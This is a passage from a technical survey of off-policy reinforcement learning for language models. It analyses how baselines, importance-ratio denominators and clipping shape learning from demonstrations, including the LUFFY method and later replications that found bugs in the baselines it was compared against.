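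The outcome depends on how the data divide between the two good actions. If action 1 stays at 30% of the data, the policy ends up on action 3 once action 3 makes up more than about 23%. More generally, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a softmax policy over a finite list of answers, trained with the data's mean reward as the baseline, ends up on whichever answer has the largest product of frequency and advantage. Language models share parameters between answers, and developers stop training long before any such limit, so in practice the rule describes only a tendency.

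### Mixing demonstrations with own samples

In mixed training, let $s$ be the share of answers from the pool, $D(y)$ the frequency of answer $y$ in the pool, $J$ the policy's mean reward and $R_D$ the pool's. The frequency of $y$ in the mixture and the mixture's mean reward are

$$\mu(y)=(1-s)\,\pi(y)+s\,D(y),\qquad V=(1-s)\,J+s\,R_D$$

With $V$ as the baseline and no division by the standard deviation, the push on $y$ is $\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V)$. The same update can be split by origin:

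$$(1-s)\,\nabla J+s\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The first term is the on-policy gradient, scaled down because fewer samples come from the policy. The second term imitates the demonstrations, weighting each by how far it scores above the baseline. The baseline appears only in this second term. In a joint group, a successful demonstration lowers the advantages of the policy's own samples, but the effects of these reductions on the gradient cancel on average and add only noise. This holds when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation and updates are plain gradient steps.

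Comparing the push with the yardstick $\pi(y)(r(y)-J)$ shows how far training over-reinforces a behavior. Treat the behavior as a single answer with reward 1, and suppose every demonstration in the pool also earns 1. The policy's mean reward then cancels out, leaving

$$\frac{\mu(y)\,(1-V)}{\pi(y)\,(1-J)}=(1-s)\left(1-s+s\,\frac{D(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)$$

For a behavior that is rare in the policy, this is roughly $s(1-s)$ times the ratio of its frequency in the pool to its frequency in the policy. The table gives values for a behavior found in half the demonstrations, with one demonstration for every seven of the model's own samples.

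| Frequency in the policy | Push relative to the on-policy push |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 548 |
| 0.1% | 55 |
| 1% | 6.2 |
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 23% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.88 |

An equally correct behavior that never appears in the pool gets a factor of 0.77, so training under-reinforces it. If the policy uses each of two correct methods once in a thousand answers, and half the demonstrations use the first method while none use the second, training reinforces the first 72 times as strongly as the second.

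Demonstrations make a rare behavior common sooner, but by a smaller factor than they increase the initial push toward it. Consider a policy with only two answers, with rewards 1 and 0.2, that gives the better one once in every thousand samples. If one in eight training samples is a demonstration of the better answer, the initial push is 110 times the on-policy one. (The earlier estimate of 125 ignored the demonstrations' effect on the mean.) With a step size of 1, on-policy training needs about 630 updates to bring the better answer to 50%, and mixed training needs about 31. The speedup is only about twentyfold because on-policy training accelerates as the answer becomes more common.

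Including the policy's own samples also reduces the risk of settling on a mediocre behavior, but does not remove it. In the three-action example, suppose one answer in eight comes from the fixed data and the rest from the policy. Once the policy has stopped choosing action 1, action 3 takes over only if the policy already chooses it more than about 6% of the time. Below that, the failed demonstrations, which earn zero reward, keep the pool's mean reward under 0.8. Action 2, the mediocre behavior, then still has a positive advantage, so training keeps reinforcing it.

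### The group-relative update as a comparison of pairs

Yao and colleagues derive the group-relative update from a modest goal for a single round of training, which is to raise the expected reward while staying close to the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

The number $\tau$ sets the price of moving away. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r(y)/\tau}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. For any two answers, the rescaling cancels:

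$$r_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)}=r_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}$$

This condition must hold for every pair, whoever wrote the answers. A developer can therefore take any group, measure each pair's error in meeting the condition, and minimize the sum of the squared errors. At the start of the round $\pi$ equals $\pi_t$, so both logarithms are zero and the error for a pair is $r_1-r_2$. The first gradient step then raises the probability of the better answer in each pair and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the difference in reward. Summed over all pairs, each answer's coefficient is proportional to $r_i-\bar r$. This is the group-relative update without division by the standard deviation.

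The derivation explains why the update can be sensible on demonstrations, but it covers only one step. In the three-action example with $\tau=1$, the exact solution raises the log-odds of actions 2 and 3 over action 1 by 0.8 and 1, respectively. The first gradient step raises them by 0.306 and 0.216, so it wrongly raises action 2 more than action 3. This happens because pairs that include action 2 are more common in the data and dominate the sum.

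Further steps on the same loss would correct this. As action 2 approached its target, its logarithm would offset its reward and the push on it would shrink, while action 3 would keep rising. Ordinary training never gets that far because it takes the new policy as the reference after each step, which resets the logarithms to zero and restores the same bias toward frequent answers.

Yao and colleagues also point out that one group covers very little of what a language model could write, so even the exact minimum for that group may be a poor guide. Their experiments focus on answers from older versions of the policy, leaving expert demonstrations to future work. In off-policy runs on grade-school math problems, training with the plain update collapsed. Clipping, dropping some low-reward answers and giving high-reward ones more weight all gave better results.

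### When the best policy stays where it is

A minimal demand on any training rule is that it should leave a policy alone once that policy is optimal. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, work out which rules meet it. They consider updates that average three factors over data from another source: a weight for the whole answer, its reward minus a baseline, and the gradient of its log-probability. The reward may include a KL penalty, which lowers an answer's reward as its probability rises above that under a reference model. Their Proposition 1 leaves two possibilities:

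- Each answer's weight is proportional to its whole-answer importance ratio. This can work with or without a KL penalty.
- The reward includes a KL penalty, and at the optimum the baseline equals one particular number, the optimal "soft value".

Without a penalty, the optimal policy in the three-action example always chooses action 3. The pushes from the data are still −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042, so an unweighted update moves the policy away from this optimum. Whole-answer importance ratios would remove the pushes on the first two actions, since the optimal policy never chooses them, but these ratios vary greatly over long answers.

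A penalty changes what counts as optimal. With penalty weight $\beta$ and reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and the penalized reward

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

is then the same for every answer. This common value is the soft value. Suppose the reference model chooses the three actions equally often and $\beta=0.5$. The optimal policy chooses them with probabilities 0.075, 0.371 and 0.554, and each has a penalized reward of 0.746. Their mean is 0.746 under any mixture of data, so if the baseline is the mean penalized reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy stays put. The data still contain six times as much of action 2 as of action 3, but this no longer matters at the optimum.

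Cao and colleagues show that this update is gradient descent on the variance of the penalized reward. The update uses the pairwise loss from the previous derivation, except that the reference stays fixed, which lets the logarithms build up and take effect.

The proposition gives only necessary conditions, so a rule that meets one of them may still move a poor policy in a poor direction. The second option also requires that an answer's tokens determine everything that happens, which can fail when a model uses tools with unpredictable outputs. The guarantee that Cao and colleagues prove for the mean baseline assumes data that cover the behavior of every policy under consideration, and a few model solutions per problem fall far short of that.

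Common recipes for adding demonstrations generally meet neither condition. GRPO applies importance ratios to single tokens, not whole answers. In the original GRPO, the KL penalty is not part of the advantage, so the baseline is the mean of the raw rewards, and many implementations drop the penalty. Adding a demonstration to the group changes none of this. A separate imitation loss weights every demonstration equally, so it leaves an optimal policy unchanged only if the demonstration pool already matches that policy's distribution of answers. When a developer supplies the opening of a solution and blocks the gradient on it, training reinforces only the part the policy writes. The baseline is then neutral for the prompt with the opening attached, not for the original prompt.

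One recent method, from *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026), by design uses no importance weights or clipping to correct for off-policy samples. An older copy of the policy generates the answers and serves as the reference. Training fits the log-ratio between the policy and this copy to each answer's reward minus an estimated soft value. The copy could lag more than 400 gradient steps behind the policy without destabilizing training. The method matched DeepCoder, a public coding model trained with a version of GRPO, while using about a third as many generated answers. However, all the answers came from earlier versions of the same model.

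Extending this approach to demonstrations looks feasible. The variance loss needs only the reference model's probability for each answer, which a developer can compute for any text, including one a human wrote. The soft-value estimate used by Ritter and colleagues would need more care. It averages over samples from the reference model, so a successful demonstration in the group would bias it upward.

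The KL penalty also limits how much the model can learn from a demonstration. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer with probability 0.001, and a correct answer earns 1 while everything else earns 0. The optimal policy then gives the correct answer only 0.7% of the time at $\beta=0.5$, but 96% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. A developer who adds demonstrations because the model cannot solve a problem would need to use a small $\beta$ or accept that the demonstrated solution stays rare.

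### Lowering the baseline on purpose

A developer can adjust the baseline to steer off-policy training. Arnal and colleagues set it slightly below the mean reward, a method they call asymmetric REINFORCE. They reason that a model can learn from its own failures but has less to learn from another model's, which it might never have produced.

With a baseline of $\bar r-\delta$, the update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]+\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

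The second term trains the policy to imitate everything in the data, good or bad. In a mixed group, the policy's own samples contribute nothing to this term on average, which leaves an imitation loss on the demonstrations with weight $s\delta$. This loss does not depend on their rewards, and it makes their unscored traits more likely too. If every answer in a group fails, each one gets the advantage $\delta$, so the policy is trained to imitate even a failed demonstration.

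The own-sample mean from the previous section has the same effect when demonstrations have high rewards. It is lower than the mixture's mean by $s(R_D-J)$. If one sample in eight is a demonstration, the policy's average reward is 0.2, and every demonstration has a reward of 1, the difference is 0.1.

Papers write the shift with different signs, which makes it easy to apply the method backwards.

| Source | Baseline as written | Setting that adds imitation |
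|---|---|---|
| Arnal and colleagues | mean $+\,\delta V$ | $\delta V$ below zero |
| Yao and colleagues | mean $-\,\beta$ | $\beta$ above zero |
| Cao and colleagues | mean $-\,\delta$ | $\delta$ above zero |
| Le Roux and colleagues | $c$, with no mean | $c$ below zero |
| Decugis and colleagues | mean $+\,\delta_A$ | $\delta_A$ below zero |

Decugis and colleagues say that Arnal and colleagues recommend a $\delta_A$ of 0.01, which would raise the baseline. In the original paper, Arnal and colleagues recommend about −0.1, with rewards of 1 and −1. This is equivalent to lowering the baseline by about 0.05 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

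For a softmax over a finite list, Arnal and colleagues derive where training ends for any baseline $b$ below the data's mean reward $V^\mu$:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(r(y)-b)-\kappa,\ 0\big)}{V^\mu-b}$$

The constant $\kappa$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Applied to the three-action data, the formula gives these results:

| Baseline | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
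| 0.58 (the mean) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.805 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.828 | 0.172 | 0.834 |
| −1 | 0.190 | 0.684 | 0.127 | 0.673 |

In this example, the policy keeps the best action only if the baseline is below 0.4, so lowering the baseline slightly is not enough. A very low baseline turns training into plain imitation, and the average reward falls back toward the data's average of 0.58.

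Keeping the best action in the policy helps if the developer then collects fresh data from the trained policy. With a baseline of 0, each complete round of training multiplies an action's frequency by its reward and rescales. Action 3 gains 25% on action 2 each round and overtakes it after nine rounds. With the mean as the baseline, the first round permanently eliminates action 3. Arnal and colleagues prove that every round with a baseline below the mean maintains or improves the expected reward, and that the rounds reach the best possible reward only if the baseline is low enough. A demonstration pool usually stays fixed, so this gradual recovery can't happen for the data drawn from it.

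Cao and colleagues give a further reason to lower the baseline, provided training also includes the KL penalty. They show that under certain conditions, the added imitation term has the same effect as training the policy against the least favorable reward function consistent with the data, which means assuming the worst about answers the data do not cover. Researchers who train policies on fixed datasets call this pessimism, and it prevents a policy from drifting toward untested answers that merely look good.

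Pessimism reduces how much the data must cover. The trained policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover no others. This suits a pool of expert solutions, which typically shows little besides good behavior. The shift used in the proof is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ prompts, so it is small when data are plentiful. The proof does not apply to the original method, which has no KL penalty.

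The experiments support the claim that a lower baseline stabilizes training, but the results are less consistent on how much it improves accuracy. Arnal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and updated the policy that generated the answers only every 250 steps. All seven runs with the mean as the baseline collapsed, while runs with the baseline 0.1 below the mean were more stable. Accuracy tended to improve as the baseline approached the mean from below. In this setting, the method learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy.

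Lei and colleagues tested a variant on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and found much smaller gains. Their variant lowers the baseline halfway from the group's mean reward to its minimum and divides by the standard deviation, so it is not an exact replication. With answers 32 to 47 updates old, it averaged 48.4% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. With answers 64 to 79 updates old, it averaged 47.2%, compared with 47.0% for GRPO. GRPO had reached 57.8% with nearly fresh answers, so the lower baseline recovered little of the accuracy lost to stale data. The method Lei and colleagues propose, which weights tokens by importance ratios that take the preceding text into account, reached 59.4% with the newer set of stale answers and 58.3% with the older set.

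A lower baseline also makes the advantages in each group sum to a positive number, which Decugis and colleagues found makes entropy collapse. Arnal and colleagues found instead that diversity disappeared when the baseline was too high. The results probably differ because of the age of the samples. With nearly fresh samples, shifting the baseline barely changes the average gradient, and Decugis and colleagues attribute the shift's effect partly to the Adam optimizer, which rescales even tiny residual gradients on tokens that never appear in the samples. With samples up to 250 steps old, the shift pulls the policy back toward an earlier, more varied version of itself. With demonstrations, it would pull the policy toward the demonstration pool instead, so whether a lower baseline preserves variety depends on how varied that pool is.

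## Importance ratios and the choice of denominator

Importance ratios can remove the biases of uncorrected demonstrations, but the exact correction is unusable on long answers. Developers use approximations instead, and which approximation they choose largely determines which parts of a demonstration the model learns.

### The exact correction

Suppose a demonstrator writes answer $y$ with probability $D(y)$. Weighting each demonstration by $\pi(y)/D(y)$ recovers the on-policy gradient:

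$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)}\,(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=\sum_y\pi(y)\,(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla J$$

The demonstrator's probability cancels, so if the demonstrations cover everything the policy might write, how often a behavior appears in them does not affect how much training amplifies or suppresses it.

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios:

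$$\frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)}=\prod_{t}w_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{D(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the token ratios vary independently around an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average squared weight of an answer is then 1.01 raised to its length, which is 145 at 500 tokens and 440 million at 2,000. The average weight is still 1, so a few answers account for nearly all the weight and the gradient estimate is mostly noise. For this reason, *VESPO* (2026) calls plain importance sampling impractical, and Cao and colleagues chose not to use it.

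Demonstrations usually have importance weights close to zero. If the policy gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability 10% lower than the demonstrator does, the weight is $0.9^{1000}$, or about $10^{-46}$. In theory, a few answers with enormous weights offset these small ones, but a real pool is very unlikely to contain them.

Some of the variance is avoidable. The ratios after token $t$ matter only for judging how well the policy would have continued from there. Lei and colleagues show that if the advantage already measures this, the exact weight for token $t$ is the prefix importance ratio, the product of the ratios up to and including $t$. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this weight varies less than the whole-answer ratio, especially near the start of an answer. But GRPO computes its advantage from the finished answer's reward,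 so if an expert completes a proof that the policy would have gotten wrong, the prefix ratio does not correct for the expert's better ending.

### One ratio per token

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that GRPO's token ratios correct the choice of each token given the text before it, but don't correct for that text coming from a different distribution. Suppose a demonstration opens with a substitution the policy would almost never try. The substitution gets a tiny weight, but the routine algebra after it gets nearly full weight, even though the policy would almost never reach that point.

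Token ratios therefore give an unbiased gradient for a substitute objective, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* notes that an update on it can lower the true expected reward. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the difference between the whole-answer and token-level gradients for one answer by

$$|A|\,(e^{\Lambda}-1)\sum_t\|\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\|$$

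where $\Lambda$ is the sum of the absolute logarithms of the token ratios. If 1,000 ratios are each off by 0.1%, the factor $e^\Lambda-1$ is 1.7. If they are each off by 1%, the bound is too large to tell a developer anything useful.

Token ratios can still be safe when the policies are close. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) proves a guarantee for training that penalizes movement away from a reference policy, provided the token ratios stay near 1. The allowed deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the answer's length. At 10,000 tokens, ratios within about 1% of 1 could satisfy such a limit, even though their product might reach $e^{100}$. A demonstration with even one token ratio of 0.002 would be far outside the limit.

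Other methods are designed to keep some information about the whole answer. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which *VESPO* criticizes for hiding length. If every token ratio is 0.99, the true weight is 0.37 for a 100-token answer and 0.00004 for a 1,000-token answer, but GSPO gives both 0.99. MinPRO, proposed by Lei and colleagues, multiplies each token's ratio by the smallest ratio before it. This stabilized training on stale samples from the model itself. Applied to the demonstration with the unusual substitution, it would also shrink the weight of everything after the substitution, removing most of what the model could learn from the demonstration.

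### Four denominators

For a demonstrated token with current probability $p$, all the common choices give an update of the form

$$A\,\frac{\nabla p}{d}=A\,\frac{p}{d}\,\nabla\log p$$

where $d$ is the denominator. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats $d$ as a design choice separate from the advantage. Leaving out the ratio amounts to setting $d=p$ at every step, as imitation does. The table gives the weight $p/d$ for a token the policy finds likely ($p=0.9$, with a demonstrator probability of 0.95) and one it finds unlikely ($p=0.001$, with a demonstrator probability of 0.5).

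| Denominator | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's true probability | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| Model's own probability before the update | 1 | 1 |
| Constant 1 | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| No ratio | 1 | 1 |

The true probability is often unavailable even when a model wrote the demonstration. Published datasets usually omit that probability, and two models may split the same text into different tokens.

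Using the model's own earlier probability as the denominator treats the demonstration as if the model had written it. The ratio is exactly 1 on the first gradient step, so it doesn't correct for the demonstration's origin. On later steps with the same batch, the ratio moves away from 1, and clipping may then remove the token's gradient.

Setting the denominator to 1 treats the demonstrator as certain of every token. This is easier to defend if the pool holds only one solution per prompt, because drawing from the pool always returns that solution. However, the resulting ratio is always less than or equal to the ratio computed with the original writer's probabilities.

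Tokens with the same weight but different probabilities get different pushes, because the push on a token's logit is its weight times $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Without a ratio, a token with probability 0.1% gets a push of 0.999 and one with probability 90% gets 0.1. With a denominator of 1, the pushes are about 0.001 and 0.09, so the likely token gets the larger one. In a model with only two possible tokens, small steps and a fixed advantage, raising a token from 0.1% to 50% takes about 128 times as many updates with a denominator of 1 as with no ratio.

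The choice of denominator also determines how much training over-reinforces a behavior. In the earlier example, the policy uses a method in one of every thousand answers, and demonstrations of that method fill one of every eight places. Suppose the demonstrator always uses the method, so its true probability under the demonstrator is 1. The method may be rare under the policy because it requires one token with probability 0.001, or because it requires ten tokens with probability 0.5 each. The table shows the total push on those tokens, including the push from the policy's own samples, relative to the on-policy push.

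| Weight on the demonstration | One token at 0.001 | Ten tokens at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Token ratio with denominator 1 | 1 | 65 |
| No ratio, or the model's own earlier probability | 126 | 129 |

Token-level importance ratios limit the influence of a single surprising token but barely limit that of a sequence of mildly unfamiliar tokens, even when the two are equally unlikely. They therefore favor behavior in which each token is close to what the policy would already produce.

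Exact correction also works against the purpose of adding demonstrations, because it restores the near-zero updates that on-policy training gives to behaviors the policy rarely produces. It therefore most shrinks the influence of the demonstrations the model could learn the most from. A developer who wants the model to learn something new has to accept some bias and decide how much to allow and on which tokens.

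### LUFFY

Yan and colleagues designed their method, LUFFY, to address this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on about 45,000 problems. Each group of eight included one demonstration from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. They kept only R1 solutions verified by a checker and no longer than 8,192 tokens. Training ran for 500 steps without a KL penalty.

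"Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance" sets the denominator to 1 for R1's tokens, so each ratio is the probability that the model being trained gives the token. This avoids the mismatch between the two models' tokenizers and lets existing datasets be used. The paper also leaves these ratios unclipped, because clipping limits centered on 1 make little sense for ratios that can't exceed 1.

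The plain version's validation score rose well above that of on-policy training early on, but then stalled, and the two later converged. Entropy also fell much faster than in on-policy training. With a denominator of 1, the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ and almost zero for unlikely tokens. The model therefore became more certain about R1 tokens it already considered plausible and learned little from unfamiliar ones. As its own samples became more alike, it also had fewer alternatives to explore.

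The repair, which Yan and colleagues call policy shaping, replaces the ratio $w$ of each R1 token with

$$f(w)=\frac{w}{w+0.1}$$

Because $w=p$ here, differentiating gives the token a new weight on $\nabla\log p$:

$$p\,f'(p)=\frac{0.1\,p}{(p+0.1)^2}$$

| Token probability | Plain weight | Shaped weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0098 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
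| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Shaping raises the weight of tokens with probabilities below about 0.22 and lowers the weight of the rest. Tokens with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9 now receive almost the same push on their logits, about 0.0098 and 0.009. In the earlier comparison, with shaping, over-reinforcement falls from 65 to 19 for the ten moderately likely tokens and rises from 1 to about 2 for the single unlikely token.

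For very rare tokens, though, the shaped weight is still only about ten times the probability. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which adapts models to medicine, calls this problem "gradient starvation" and argues that such methods do not remove it. In the two-token model, shaping takes about 16 times as many updates as imitation to raise a token from 0.1% to 50%. The weight peaks at a probability of 0.1, so shaping could reinforce a verbal habit of R1's that the model already shows occasionally much more strongly than a reasoning step the model almost never produces.

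### Results in 2025

LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for on-policy training, 44.1 for imitation alone and 48.2 for imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Adding an imitation loss to reinforcement learning scored only 40.1. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, LUFFY averaged 57.8, barely above on-policy training (57.3) but far above imitation (47.5). The paper's larger headline gain of 6.2 points is relative to an earlier published model.

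During training, LUFFY's reward at first fell below the on-policy run's while its answers grew longer, approaching the length of R1's. Its reward then rose above the on-policy run's. The on-policy run's entropy was close to zero after about 200 steps, while LUFFY's stayed higher throughout.

The model trained with LUFFY also learned much of R1's wording. On 1,000 held-out problems, the BLEU score, which measures how much the wording of its answers overlaps with R1's, was 8.8 after on-policy training, 44.8 after LUFFY and 57.5 after imitation. Yan and colleagues present this as selective imitation. LUFFY's score is much closer to the score for full imitation than to the one for on-policy training, which suggests that the model learned many traits that the reward did not score along with the reasoning.

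The strongest evidence for demonstrations came from a test on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that is weaker at mathematics. Yan and colleagues trained it on an easy set of 7,300 problems that R1 had solved within 2,000 tokens, and on a hard set of 25,400 problems that R1 had solved within 4,000. On-policy training worked on the easy set, but its reward fell to zero on the hard one. LUFFY's reward rose on both. LUFFY averaged 13.2 on the benchmarks, above on-policy training's 9.6 but below the 17.1 of the instruction-tuned model that LLaMA's developer released.

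The ablation on the Qwen model separates the parts of the method.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| On-policy | 45.5 |
| On-policy with shaping | 42.0 |
| On-policy without clipping | 44.9 |
| Plain mixture with R1 solutions | 44.4 |
| Mixture with shaping | 47.8 |
| Mixture with shaping, without clipping of own samples | 50.1 |

Adding R1 solutions with a denominator of 1 and no shaping gave slightly worse results than leaving them out. Shaping then added 3.4 points, and removing the clip on the model's own samples added another 2.3. The objective in the LUFFY paper keeps that clip, as does the description of LUFFY in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026). The version with shaping and the clip scored 47.8, slightly below the paper's own result for imitation followed by reinforcement learning, so LUFFY's advantage over that baseline depended on removing the clip.

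The constant 0.1 also matters. Yan and colleagues tried five values from 0.05 to 0.5, and every alternative was notably worse. Setlur and colleagues also settled on 0.1 in their reproduction after trying 0.01 and 0.2.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Yan and colleagues support Mixed-Policy GRPO with a theorem about the expected reward $J$. It assumes that the gradient of $J$ changes smoothly, with constant $S$, and that no single example's gradient exceeds $\sigma$. All importance weights must lie between positive limits $\underline w$ and $\overline w$. With a suitable step size, $K$ updates then satisfy

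$$\min_{k<K}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,(J^*-J_0)\,S\,\overline w}{K\,\underline w}}$$

where $J_0$ and $J^*$ are the initial and best possible rewards. At some point in a long run, then, the gradient becomes small.

Under a softmax, a policy that always gives the same answer has a gradient of zero, whether the answer is good or bad, so a small gradient does not show which behavior the policy has settled on. In the three-action example, the theorem's conclusion holds whether the policy always chooses the action with reward 0.8 or always chooses the one with reward 1. The theorem therefore does not rule out the collapse in entropy that shaping was meant to prevent.

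The proof also wrongly assumes that the average of the weighted gradients equals the ordinary average multiplied by a positive weight, which fails when the weights differ between examples. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −2, their average is 0.5, but weights of 0.1 and 1 change it to −0.85. The weighted update then moves in the wrong direction, even though both weights are positive and bounded.

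The theorem also requires clipped weights for whole answers, while LUFFY uses unclipped weights for tokens. If the weights range from 0.001 to 1, the bound requires a thousand times as many updates as it would with equal weights, and whole-answer weights can be far smaller than 0.001. A separate argument that shaping reduces variance assumes that the original weights average 1. With a denominator of 1, no weight can exceed 1, so the average is below 1 unless the model assigns every token a probability of 1.

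### Replications and corrected baselines

In later experiments, reported in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of LUFFY's apparent advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the imitation baselines. One bug, in the training library DeepSpeed, discarded all but the first portion of each batch's gradient when the optimizer ran on the CPU. The other gave small portions of a batch too much influence on the loss. LUFFY ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug affected only the method it was compared against.

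| Method | Yan and colleagues | *MOER* | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 44.1 | – | 52.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | – | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 48.4 | 46.3 |

With the bugs fixed, imitation alone scores higher than LUFFY originally did. The gap is wider on LLaMA, where LUFFY averaged 14.4 over five benchmarks, imitation averaged 33.9, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7. Demonstrations do help LLaMA learn where on-policy training fails, but mixing them into groups was much less effective than imitation.

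The rerun of LUFFY used a single random seed, and the experiments cover only mathematics and two models. Limozin and colleagues also note that mixed training might still help after a proper imitation stage, which nobody had tested. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the importance ratio, because imitation training differed in more than giving unlikely tokens full weight. It also used a learning rate fifty times LUFFY's and went through the data three times.

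Other groups have had trouble with stability. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), LUFFY often did worse than its on-policy counterpart and collapsed partway through training, which the paper attributes to the distance between the demonstrations and the policy. *MOER* reports collapses both on a 14-billion-parameter model and when training took four gradient steps per batch. It attributes them to removing the clip for the model's own samples, the change that had produced LUFFY's best score.

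*RePO: Bridging On-Policy Learning and Off-Policy Knowledge* (2026), which is unrelated to the earlier method called RePO, instead attributes the collapse to the forced conversion of the stronger model's tokens into the trained model's vocabulary. This explanation is less convincing because LUFFY, with a denominator of 1, needs no probabilities from the stronger model, and imitation involves the same conversion without collapsing.

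### Alternative weightings

Newer methods mostly change the weight given to unlikely tokens. An appendix to *MOER* compares several of these methods by their weight on $\nabla p$. Multiplying that weight by $p$ gives the weight on $\nabla \log p$, which is the scale used here, before multiplying by any advantage.

| Method | Weight at 0.001 | Weight at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.001 | 0.09 |
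| *MOER* | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| LUFFY | 0.0098 | 0.09 |
| TRAPO | 0.01 | 1 |
| Ordinary imitation | 1 | 1 |

TRAPO gives tokens with a probability of at least 0.1 the full imitation weight and reduces the weight in proportion to probability below that. *MOER* multiplies the same weight by 0.2. The paper describes all these objectives as softened forms of imitation, which is fair for familiar tokens, but their weights for unfamiliar tokens span a thousandfold range.

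*MOER* tested how much the difference matters by swapping loss functions within its own method, which shows the model progressively shorter openings of an expert solution. The average mathematics score was 49.1 with its own loss, 48.9 with CHORD's and 48.2 with LUFFY's, gaps small enough to be noise. LUFFY's loss produced high entropy, which the paper attributes to too much weight on unlikely tokens. The paper's figures for imitation and for imitation followed by reinforcement learning match those of Yan and colleagues to the decimal, so its claim to outperform those two methods depends on the weakened baselines.

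*Beyond Where to Look* (2026), which trains models that handle images and text, keeps the demonstrator's true probability in the denominator and adds a bounded bonus for tokens that the policy underestimates. Because the bonus multiplies the ratio, the weight still approaches zero for tokens the policy almost never produces. *HuatuoGPT-3* uses a method called OnePO, which removes the weight's dependence on the policy's probability for such tokens.

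Hou and colleagues drop the importance ratio and multiply the ordinary imitation gradient by the group-relative advantage. In their experiments on new facts, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 35.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.4% when they substituted LUFFY's objective. On a second test, where the new facts contradicted what the model had already learned, the scores were 43.7% and 29.6%.

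One argument is that as the importance ratio approaches zero, the model learns only from the penalties on its own failures and forgets without acquiring the fact. The model would learn only from those penalties, but equal penalties on its own samples should cause more noise than steady forgetting.

Importance ratios can make facts hard to learn. In a mathematical solution, most tokens follow predictably from the preceding ones, so a model can learn a good deal even if the surprising steps get little weight. In an answer about an unfamiliar person, the surprising token may be the name or date the model needs to learn, and if the ratio suppresses that token, the model learns little from the answer.

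## What clipping removes from a demonstration

The importance ratio sets how much weight a demonstrated token gets, and clipping removes that weight when the ratio passes a fixed limit. Training recipes use different denominators in the ratio, so the same limit removes different parts of a demonstration.

### The one-sided mask

For a single token with ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$, GRPO maximizes

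$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and an advantage of 1, a token with a ratio of 1.5 has an unclipped term of 1.5 and a clipped term of 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which is constant, so the token contributes no gradient. At a ratio of 0.5, the terms are 0.5 and 0.8. The minimum is 0.5, which depends on the ratio, so the token still contributes a gradient.

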